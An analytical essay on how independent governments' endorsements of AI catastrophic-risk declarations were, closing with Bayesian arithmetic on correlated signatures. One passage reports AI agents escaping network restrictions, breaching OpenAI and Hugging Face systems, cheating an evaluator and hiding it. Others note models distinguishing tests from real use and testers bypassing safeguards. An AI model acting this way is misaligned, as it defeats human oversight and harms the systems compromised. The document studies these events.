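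The Chinese description of runaway AI resembles the one in the Western papers on dangerous capabilities. This may reflect borrowing, or the influence of Chinese scientists who had shared the worry for years and signed the extinction statement. The committee published the first version in both Chinese and English, so it was presumably also writing for foreign readers.

| Assessment | Main evidence | View of catastrophic harm |
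|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper | Published research | Possible, but "hotly disputed" |
| UK government, future risks | Published research and over 50 experts | Too little evidence to rule it out; many experts think it very unlikely |
| UK government, security risks to 2025 | Intelligence, research and experts | None given |
| House of Lords committee | About 40 witnesses and written evidence | Unlikely within three years |
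| French AI commission | Members' expertise and hearings | Warns against demonising AI |
| Gladstone AI, for the State Department | Over 200 conversations | Extinction possible in the worst case |
| RAND, for Homeland Security | Published research | Very uncertain; AI may worsen other disasters |
| Chinese standards committee | None presented | Loss of control is a future risk |

Nobody tested a model for any of these eight. The Lords and the French commission were more sceptical than the declaration their governments had signed, although neither denied that catastrophe was possible. If all these bodies had merely repeated a common source, we would expect them to agree more. But most of this disagreement came out only after the governments had signed.

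### Reviews by many governments together

Governments that could not assess the risk alone could share the work. The UK government described its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) as the first comprehensive synthesis of research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI. Bengio chaired the hundred experts who worked on it, and its advisory panel included representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations and the EU. A second edition followed in February 2026.

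In the first edition, the experts reported disagreement about loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the chance modest but the harm so great that it deserved attention. The experts broadly agreed that the systems of the day were not capable of it. In the second edition they still reported disagreement about the likelihood, but added that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable.

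The report was independent of governments in that experts, rather than national representatives, decided what went into it. It was less independent of Britain and its advisers. Britain provided the staff who organised the work, and reviewers from outside government included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers also thanked Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the only frontier AI researcher in the British technology department. But Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, which had generally been less worried, also took part.

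Ministers at Seoul had an interim version of the report when they wrote in detail about severe risks. The two full editions appeared in the weeks before the Paris and New Delhi summits, where governments issued statements that left out catastrophe. If the experts' work had driven governments' positions, we would expect the full editions to have had some influence on those statements.

The United Nations created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its first chairs were Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

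The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Ressa told reporters that the members had included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule makes the report's definite claims more trustworthy, but it also favours statements about what nobody knows. Bengio's remark has the same form as the British officials' 2023 conclusion that they could not rule out an existential threat.

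Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past network restrictions in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody directed the individual steps, and the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in its first brief on a single topic, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel had a real breach to study, whereas British officials in 2023 could cite only laboratory examples of AI systems acting on unintended goals in this way.

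In the brief, the panel members concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could keep control of stronger ones. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the testing group METR (formerly ARC Evals), and wider research. The panel made its own judgement, but others had gathered the evidence, and some of it came from OpenAI, whose conduct was in question.

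Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's choice of case and how it described it. They argued that the panel had treated corporate misbehaviour as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes", and that the panel's own workings were opaque. Dignum had served on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, so she was not hostile to UN work on the subject.

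Their objection is partly unfair, since the panel's announcement did call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But it raises a fair question about what the incident proves. If OpenAI's containment was weak, the breach is mainly evidence about OpenAI. If ordinary training methods give agents goals of their own, as the panel feared, then other companies' agents should misbehave too, even when they are well contained. Incident records from several companies would help to decide between these explanations, and the panel noted that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

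The two international reviews also overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. Bengio signed the extinction statement, advised the British Taskforce, commented on the British discussion paper, chaired the International AI Safety Report and then became one of the UN panel's chairs. He was one of 100 experts on the report and is one of 40 on the panel. But the panel's preliminary report also uses a central phrase from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, "evidence dilemma", meaning that proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. Two reviews that rely on the same sources can catch each other's errors of reasoning, but not errors in the sources.

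The panel began its work after the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, so its findings cannot have informed the texts agreed there. It released the brief on 21 September 2026, the same day that leaders launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Unless governments saw a copy beforehand, as some may have, they based the Call's wording on the incident itself and other people's accounts of it.

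### Tests by state institutes

Testing models directly is the only method here that produces new evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute found that 2025 models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Success on tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

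The second result bears directly on the British officials' 2023 statement that no system could replicate itself. The institute tested the models in controlled, simplified settings, and its researchers thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The researchers also told the models what to do, so in the 2023 discussion paper's terms they measured ability, not disposition. Later models are stronger, so the 2025 figures no longer describe what AI can do, but they show how quickly its abilities were changing.

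The institute also reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the effort required had increased in some cases. The time an expert needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute would have had little reason to publish that comparison if it had wanted only to raise alarm.

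These results are first-hand, and the institute's staff could have reached conclusions that the companies disliked. But much of the testing depends on the companies' consent, and the institute's 2026 letter about Mythos 5.1 showed that a company can exclude foreign testers. The institute also did not name most of the models behind its figures, so other researchers can't easily repeat the measurements. It looked for self-replication partly because researchers in the same small field had put it on the list in 2023.

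A government needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models openly. Using a common method of bypassing safeguards, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The American commerce secretary presented the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The testers did not need the company's cooperation, but their government had an interest in the result. Anyone can repeat this kind of test on DeepSeek's models, which limits how far that interest could distort the results.

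Few other governments have comparable results. Singapore has organised joint tests with members of the institutes' network, including Kenya, and these tests give small states some direct experience. But in July 2026 the UN panel still described the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The panel also reported that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times.

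### How many had looked before they signed?

The table sorts the 29 authorities that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration according to the work they are publicly known to have done on AI risks by 1 November 2023. Work counts only if an official body wrote or commissioned it. The first three numbers are minimums because security agencies seldom publish and a paper in Indonesian or Turkish may have gone unnoticed abroad. Some of the 21 governments in the last row may therefore have known more than the table shows, but a study of chatbots and copyright would not have helped them judge the Declaration's sentence on catastrophe. The American and Chinese reports, which were out by the end of 2024, would add two more countries to the first row.

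| Known work by 1 November 2023 | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published study that examined catastrophic risk | United Kingdom | 1 |
| Study of extreme risk under way | United States | 1 |
| Published papers on nearer risks of generative AI | Australia, EU, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore | 6 |
| Not publicly established | The remaining countries | 21 |

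## Did the concern outlast its first sponsors, and what revived it?

Rishi Sunak lost the British election of July 2024, and Joe Biden left office in January 2025. Their governments had drafted the Bletchley Declaration and the list of dangers in the G7 code, so their successors' behaviour is a test of where the concern came from. A view that a state worked out for itself should survive a change of leader better than one a leader took from somebody else, because it rests on studies and trained staff, who usually stay when ministers leave.

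Whether a view outlasts its first sponsors is weak evidence of whether it was home-grown or borrowed, because governments also abandon well-founded positions. President Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, although American scientists did much of the research behind it. Borrowed views can last for years because nobody revisits them. Suppose that eight in ten home-grown views survive a new leader, and five in ten borrowed ones do. If we first thought the two origins equally likely, a view's survival would raise the chance that it was home-grown from 50 percent to about 62 percent, and its disappearance would lower that chance to about 29 percent.

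It is also hard to tell when a government has stopped believing something. A new leader may consider AI as dangerous as the last leader did but care more about growth or good relations with Washington. The speeches would change, and agencies might get new names, whether the leader had dropped the concern or only given it lower priority.

### Two refusals and two new names

The first sign of a retreat came in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister who had succeeded Sunak, said instead that the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

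Britain's refusal to sign the statement is poor evidence of whether its government still worried about dangerous AI, because the statement contained nothing about catastrophe. The government complained that the statement neglected security, which it would hardly have done if it had stopped worrying. But that explanation was also convenient, since the government wanted good relations with the new administration and could not easily say so.

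Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, called this a "sharp turn" in British policy that aligned it with American priorities. She found that the institute had removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability from its public material and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". The American institute's parent agency dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partner scientists, and in June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

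Rachovitsa is a human rights lawyer, and most of her examples concern discrimination, free expression and accountability. At Bletchley, governments had treated these as separate from the dangers of frontier AI. When British ministers announced the new name, they said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The change therefore cut more from the broad agenda Kamala Harris defended in London in 2023 than from the narrow one Sunak promoted.

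Rachovitsa also concluded that both bodies now dealt only with security, by which she meant protecting AI systems from attackers. Her description is too narrow for the British institute, which went on to measure whether models could copy themselves after it was renamed. It fits the American body better, since officials told it to study "demonstrable risks" and named cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control was not among the examples, and an official could easily dismiss it as speculative. But the administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for research on how to control and understand AI systems.

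The new vocabulary also spread. According to Rachovitsa, Britain and the United States proposed a new name for the international network of institutes, and the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". By December 2025, however, the members had removed "safety" from the network's name. It is more likely that the other governments wanted to keep the Americans involved than that they had changed their minds about the word. The United States had already skipped the network's second and third joint tests, which Britain helped to lead.

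### What the renamed bodies kept

Britain's concern seems to have outlasted Sunak, since his successors neither closed the institute nor let it shrink. CSIS's sources put its budget at about £50 million in 2024. Minfin's *Король Чарльз зібрав лідерів ШІ у Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, put it at £66 million for 2025–26, with more than 100 technical staff. The institute kept testing new models, and in September 2026 the subject was respectable enough for King Charles to meet the heads of AI companies in Scotland to discuss safeguards.

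Inertia alone can't explain a growing budget, but Labour had inherited a body with trained staff, an international reputation and privileged access to American models. Ministers therefore had good reasons to keep it even if they doubted the danger. The budget increase is better evidence that they found testing useful than that they feared a catastrophe.

American testers also kept working, and evaluated DeepSeek's models three months after the renaming. A decision in June 2026 reveals more about the administration's beliefs. It barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for an unspecified national security reason. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company had to withdraw both models from every customer to comply.

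The government would not have taken a product off the market if it had thought these models harmless. It may have feared that foreigners would misuse them, or wanted to keep a commercial and military advantage. In the same month, according to Minfin, the White House acknowledged that advanced systems posed risks to national security but argued that excessive regulation should not hold back innovation. On 14 September Trump called fears about the technology exaggerated.

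The American record therefore suggests that the government changed its priorities on misuse and perhaps its beliefs about loss of control. Biden's order of October 2023 treated a model's ability to evade human control as a reason for companies to report it. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, so we can infer little from this about his view of any single clause.

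### Endorsement without the sponsors

New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, three months after Sunak left office. It had no summit to attend or host to please, and the other signatories had stopped talking about the text. This is the best single example of the endorsement outlasting its sponsor. It is weaker evidence that New Zealand had studied the risk, because a government that joins a year later has to accept the existing wording. The network of AI safety institutes was to meet for the first time a month later, so officials may also have wanted to keep up with their allies.

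The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 left out catastrophic risk, yet nearly all the Bletchley countries signed it, including the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement. Their signatures are weak evidence that the concern had faded, because the declaration's wording followed the host's interests. The Bletchley text's wording had too, so it is also a poor measure of what the guest countries thought.

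We can learn more from governments that changed leaders and then endorsed a text like the Bletchley Declaration. Ten of the countries at Bletchley also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, and five of them (Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore) had a new head of government by then. In Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, the new leader came from a different party. Friedrich Merz's government had also founded the German institute that Olaf Scholz's government promised at Seoul.

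These five cases suggest that the concern persisted, with two reservations. First, the Call refers to "serious risks to safety and security", which is milder than catastrophe, so a new leader could sign it without sharing the earlier concern. Second, leaders who signed in 2026 may have been responding to that year's events. France is an example. Emmanuel Macron hosted the 2025 summit, whose statement left out catastrophic risk. He was still president in November 2026, when he hosted the meeting that produced a declaration naming "loss of control", so a change of leader cannot explain the shift.

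### What moved Norway

In the months before September 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without permission in several incidents. The Lithuanian report *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* (Diena.lt) attributed the rise in concern to these incidents and to apocalyptic warnings, both of which the Call also cites.

Its first sponsor, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, had not been at Bletchley. Two years earlier, he had been more interested in using AI quickly. In his *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, Støre (2024) aimed for 80 percent of the public sector to have adopted AI by the end of 2025. One speech can't establish that he was unworried, but it shows which message he chose for an audience of researchers and schoolchildren.

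In an interview with the news agency NTB five days before the Call, Støre described what had changed. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him as saying it was very thought-provoking that the leaders of three of America's largest AI companies were warning about their own businesses. The article names them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, Støre said, "we would have stepped in". He added that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how politicians should respond.

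He gave a similar account to the Norwegian newspaper VG after the launch. According to the Turkish news site Anews, he said the initiative responded to concerns that representatives of AI companies had expressed. Few heads of government have said so plainly that they were following a cue. The Anews report is second-hand, but his own words in the NTB interview support it, and he gave that interview before he had a finished text to defend.

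His argument closely resembles Sunak's in October 2023 that the developers' own warnings obliged leaders to act. It has the same weakness, since an arms manufacturer gains nothing by confessing that it has lost control, whereas an AI company might. The three men are fierce rivals, so they are less likely to have coordinated their warnings to sell a product. However, Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Musk had told Trump he opposed a proposed American body for AI standards, which is not what his warning would suggest.

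Norwegian officials were already acting before executives spoke. The country's security authority published advice about Anthropic's Mythos in May. Norges Bank's *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models* (2026) shows that by July the ESRB, an EU body that watches for financial crises, had warned about the models, and that Norway's central bank was checking how well financial institutions could withstand cyberattacks. These agencies dealt with a kind of misuse, criminals and hostile states using AI to break into banks, and may well have assessed that danger for themselves. Their published warnings don't explain why the prime minister was talking about losing control of AI.

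### Shock or cue?

The breach of Hugging Face became public in July, and the Call came two months later, within days of the executives' warnings. That timing suggests the warnings prompted it, since leaders might have acted in late July or August if the incidents alone had been enough. But governments are slow in August, and the United Nations General Assembly gave every leader a reason to have something ready for the third week of September, so the same Call might have appeared on the same day without the warnings.

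cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site, described the trigger differently, as reports of worrying abilities in the newest programs. This is compatible with Støre's account. The incidents made the warnings believable, and the warnings made the incidents look like part of a pattern. A prime minister who had heard only one of them might have left the matter to his security agencies.

The two causes also overlapped. Governments learned of several incidents because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed them, so the same companies supplied both the warnings and many of the facts. The Hugging Face breach is the best exception, since the victim was another company and could give its own account. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that narratives based on fear were the wrong way to make good decisions. He had an interest too, because Hugging Face's business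 depends on freely downloadable models, which strict rules might restrict. Even so, it is striking that he was calmer than the heads of the companies building such agents, given that OpenAI's agents had attacked his company.

If governments were merely repeating the companies, we would expect them to adopt the companies' remedies too. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada backed the idea, but the summit lunch ended without a binding decision. In July Hassabis suggested that developers could voluntarily submit models for evaluation up to 30 days before release.

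The Call is more demanding. Its signatories want pre-deployment testing to be "mandatory" and ask UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders had made the same comparison in May 2023, but it is the obvious one for anybody who wants inspections. Governments seem to have accepted the companies' account of the danger but chosen a stricter response.

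By the time of the Security Council meeting, the positions were closer. Altman and Amodei both asked for a global body to set standards, and Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman said the most important decisions could not belong to laboratories in San Francisco alone. The executives were addressing governments that had published the Call two days earlier, so each side may have influenced the other.

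### Who signed first

The list published by the Office of the President of Finland gives 20 countries and the European Commission.

| Group | Countries that signed by 21 September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At Bletchley | Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 10 |
| Nordic and Baltic states, not at Bletchley | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway | 6 |
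| Other countries not at Bletchley | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa | 4 |

Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states signed, all but Sweden and Lithuania. Sweden had held a general election eight days earlier, which may explain its absence. The regional cluster remains even without the two countries that started the initiative. Among EU members, three of the five other Nordic and Baltic states signed, compared with four of the 21 from outside the region.

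Regional clusters are typical of policy diffusion, and copying would explain this one. The speed of some replies supports that reading. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

Carney could not have assessed the risk in ten minutes, but he may have made up his mind long before the text arrived. Canada had endorsed every earlier joint statement and had its own safety institute, and he was discussing AI regulation with Macron at about the same time. It would be more informative to know how long Moldova or Kazakhstan took to agree, and whether anyone there had worked on the subject.

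Ordinary diplomacy explains the cluster at least as well as copying does. The eight Nordic and Baltic governments consult one another regularly on foreign policy, so Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would naturally have started with them. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that those requests went through the usual diplomatic channels. The sponsors had only a few days, so on this view the first list mostly reflects which governments they could reach and which could get approval before Monday.

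The 20 signatories also share an interest, since none is home to a company at the very front of the field. Norway's digital minister, asked on the radio what a call could change, conceded that it was a fair question but said there was no other solution when the research frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Støre would have stepped in at an arms factory, but he has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco.

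The American order in June had made this dependence obvious. Chan quoted a Brussels think-tank researcher who said that Europe, Canada and others could become extremely vulnerable if they lost access to advanced models, and Carney said the order showed a need to diversify. The Call reflects that worry as well as the fear of losing control of AI. It calls for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

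Shared interest can explain what the 20 asked for but not why these 20 signed first, since Italy, Poland, Portugal and many others depend just as much on American models. DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian summary of interviews in Politico, noted the absence of France, Italy and Poland.

The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reported that nine more countries joined shortly after the launch, bringing the total to 29 or 30, depending on whether the first list is counted as 20 or 21. Their reasons would be worth knowing, because late signatories had more time to think and fewer ties to the sponsors. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister described an online meeting of leaders that Støre and Stubb had hosted. He proposed a pilot scheme for reporting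 AI incidents and near misses, as airlines do. A follow-up after five weeks is a modest sign that some signatories were serious.

### What the critics said

The Norwegian experts interviewed in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) did not dispute the danger. Morten Goodwin, a professor of artificial intelligence, said that the Call had no real power and that Støre's signature would not steer an American company. The law professor Malcolm Langford called it a promise to make rules rather than the rules themselves. He thought politicians needed to show they were acting after weeks of predictions of doom, even though they knew they had no power over American firms.

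Under Langford's explanation, a prime minister whose voters are frightened has a reason to sign whether or not he shares their fear. If many governments faced similarly frightened publics in September, this would be a common shock that worked through domestic politics, and it would produce the same signatories as genuine alarm among leaders.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, disputed the diagnosis, telling reporters that politicians were losing control over the companies that make the technology rather than over the technology, according to cash.ch. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and thought that prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness.

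This criticism bears on where the concern came from, because if leaders took their account of the problem from executives, they may also have taken the assumption that the danger lies in the technology and is everyone's problem, which suits the firms that built it. The Call is not as soft on companies as this suggests, since it addresses its first demand to them. But it does not mention liability or existing law on hacking, and the European Commission, whose president signed it, already has legal powers over the providers of general-purpose models. Spielkamp's remedy would be enough only if careless companies caused the incidents, and the evidence from the Hugging Face breach does not settle whether they did.

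### The powers that stayed out

Washington rejected the Call's main proposal almost at once. At the United Nations, Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against drifting towards global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported both remarks. It also reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that week on a hotline for alerting each other to high-risk AI incidents. Trump ruled out closer cooperation, saying "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot".

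This is an argument from competition. Trump did not claim that AI was safe, and a hotline for dangerous incidents makes little sense unless both sides think such incidents can happen. Four days later, on 29 September, he and six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The administration would accept some precautions as long as American companies ran them and no foreign body could slow those companies down.

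China did not sign the Call either, though its objections were different. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN had an important role and asked for a global framework based on consensus. He also criticised exclusive groups that force countries to pick sides, meaning an American-led alliance on supply chains. Beijing had said much the same in 2023, so its position has been fairly stable. But China had the same leader throughout, so its case can't show whether the concern survives a change of leader.

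One explanation for Britain's absence is that it hoped to host the main negotiation itself, and so had little reason to join somebody else's. According to Stanciuc, Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by September 2026, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. Sunak had similar ambitions in 2023. Britain's wish to lead on AI has thus survived two changes of prime minister, and it fits the country's record at least as well as a steady fear of catastrophe does.

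### Paris in November

France, Japan and Britain, three of the six powers missing from the Call, signed the Paris declaration of 9 November seven weeks later. The other six governments that signed were Sierra Leone and five that had signed the Call, namely Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Nine companies also signed. In the text published by the Dutch government, the signatories cite the Call, the Evian meeting and the Security Council session as groundwork, presenting the declaration as one step in a series.

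Seven of the nine AI companies that AP listed for the Evian lunch in June also signed in Paris: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google DeepMind and Japan's Sakana did not sign, while Hugging Face and Microsoft signed without being on AP's list. France hosted both meetings, so the overlap probably reflects its guest list. But it also means that executives who had pressed their own proposals on the G7 leaders were now co-signing a text with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had described the Evian proposal as one in which states would share some oversight duties with the companies, and had urged leaders to add civil society and enforcement.

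| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Developers "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", where appropriate |
| International body | An institution "able to set standards, enable verification" | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
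| Incidents | "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | "rapid alert systems", building on existing arrangements |
| Control | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | "model misalignment, including loss of control" |
| Shutting models down | None | "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" |

The Paris signatories were vaguer about testing and much vaguer about a new international body. We would expect this if companies had a say in the wording, although Japan and Britain may have wanted the same changes. The later text is stronger in other places. Developers commit to being able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The phrase "loss of control"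 is plainer than anything in the Call, and much closer to what researchers were writing in 2023.

When governments and companies sign together, their signatures may not be independent evidence of the risk. If French officials learned of the risk from OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's signature adds no evidence to France's. The test results that the signatories promised to publish would be better evidence.

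Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quoted the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who approved of the contents but expected them to fail without regulators to follow them up. It also reported that Carney had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere ahead of the previous week's budget. Canada signed a safety declaration alongside a company in which it was investing public money. It can sincerely want both safety and a national champion, but we can no longer infer much from its signature about how it would choose if the two conflicted.

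Six days later, the United States and nine partners signed a different sort of text, the San Francisco Declaration, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries except Qatar had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain and Japan signed in both Paris and San Francisco within a week, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Call.

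The State Department said the agreement was needed because no nation could secure the foundations of "the SI era" (SI means super intelligence) alone. Three years earlier, the idea that AI might far exceed human abilities appeared in official texts mostly as something to fear. The American government now takes that prospect seriously enough to build an alliance around it, but is mainly concerned with who will own the chips.

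## How much evidence does each additional signature add?

A government's signature is evidence of a risk only if the government would be more likely to sign if the risk were real than if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 means the signature is not evidence either way. To update a belief, we multiply its odds by the ratio. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent.

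In the examples below, a "real" risk is one serious enough to justify expensive precautions. Nobody has measured how likely governments are to sign when a risk is real or when it isn't, so the numbers are illustrations.

### Twenty-eight signatures

The examples use the 28 countries at Bletchley and leave out the European Union, because six of its members signed for themselves. Suppose an assessment finds serious danger 60 percent of the time if the risk is real and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. A finding of danger has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is modest because the evidence in 2023 was thin. Suppose also, for now, that a government signs only if it believes the danger is real.

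If all 28 governments made separate assessments, we multiply together 28 factors of 1.5 and get about 85,000. If they all repeated one assessment, 27 of them would have signed whatever their own work might have shown, so the product stays at 1.5. If three made separate assessments and the other 25 copied, the product is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

| How the 28 governments reached their view | Total likelihood ratio | A 10 percent belief becomes |
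|---|---|---|
| All separately | About 85,000 | 99.99 percent |
| Three separately, 25 by copying | About 3.4 | 27 percent |
| All from one source | 1.5 | 14 percent |

The same signatures could therefore be close to proof or almost worthless as evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 85,000, even someone who initially put the risk at one in a thousand would end up almost 99 percent sure. That is absurd when experts still disagree, so the assumption that the assessments were separate must be wrong.

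*Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) simulates something like the middle case. It combines the scores of 20 agents who tend to make the same mistakes with those of four independent agents. Enlarging the group of 20 mostly added redundant information, while adding independent agents improved the best methods. One voting rule that worked perfectly when all the agents were independent did worse as the group of 20 grew, because it tended to ignore the independent agents.

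### Judgements that partly overlap

Real governments usually fall somewhere between copying and complete independence. Averaging many judgements cancels the mistakes that people make separately but leaves the mistakes they share, as *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows for panels of experts. Statisticians therefore calculate an *effective number*, the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as the actual group:

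effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. For 28 governments, a correlation of 0.2 gives 28 / 6.4, or about 4.4 effective judges, and 0.5 gives 28 / 14.5, or about 1.9. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.2 a thousand signatories would still count as fewer than five effective judges.

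Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same formula for combining forecasts. The effective number of signatures multiplies the logarithm of the odds, so we raise the likelihood ratio for one signature to that power. If each signature has a ratio of 1.5, the 28 signatures together have a ratio of about 5.9 when the correlation is 0.2 and about 2.2 when it is 0.5.

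Kahn's derivation assumes that the experts' log odds follow a bell curve, that the experts are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, and that every pair is equally correlated. Governments don't meet these conditions. Some knew far more than others, and Ireland and the Netherlands probably shared more information with each other than either did with China. Signatures are also yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, so the formula is only a rough guide.

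Kahn also shows the effect of ignoring the overlap. Two forecasters give an event chances of 70 and 80 percent, and the starting belief is 50 percent. The combined forecast should be 76 percent if their judgements are almost identical in origin (a correlation of 0.95), and 88 percent if they are independent. In his simulations, a rule that treated ten overlapping experts as independent scored worse and worse as he added experts.

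The effective-number formula can overstate the value of unanimity. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group whose members all copy one signal with a fixed probability and otherwise decide separately, and shows that the effective number doesn't determine how the group's majority behaves. Suppose any single judgment of the risk is right 60 percent of the time, and there is a 20 percent chance that all 28 governments copy one source, which makes the correlation between any two of them 0.2. If they judged separately, all 28 would find danger less than once in a million cases, even if the risk were real. So when all 28 sign, they almost certainly copied, and their signatures multiply the odds that the risk is real by 1.5, as one signature would, instead of by the formula's 5.9.

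Unanimous groups can also be wrong surprisingly often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors were unconnected, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. (These correlations apply to hidden scores behind each verdict, so they are not quite the same as ρ in the formula.)

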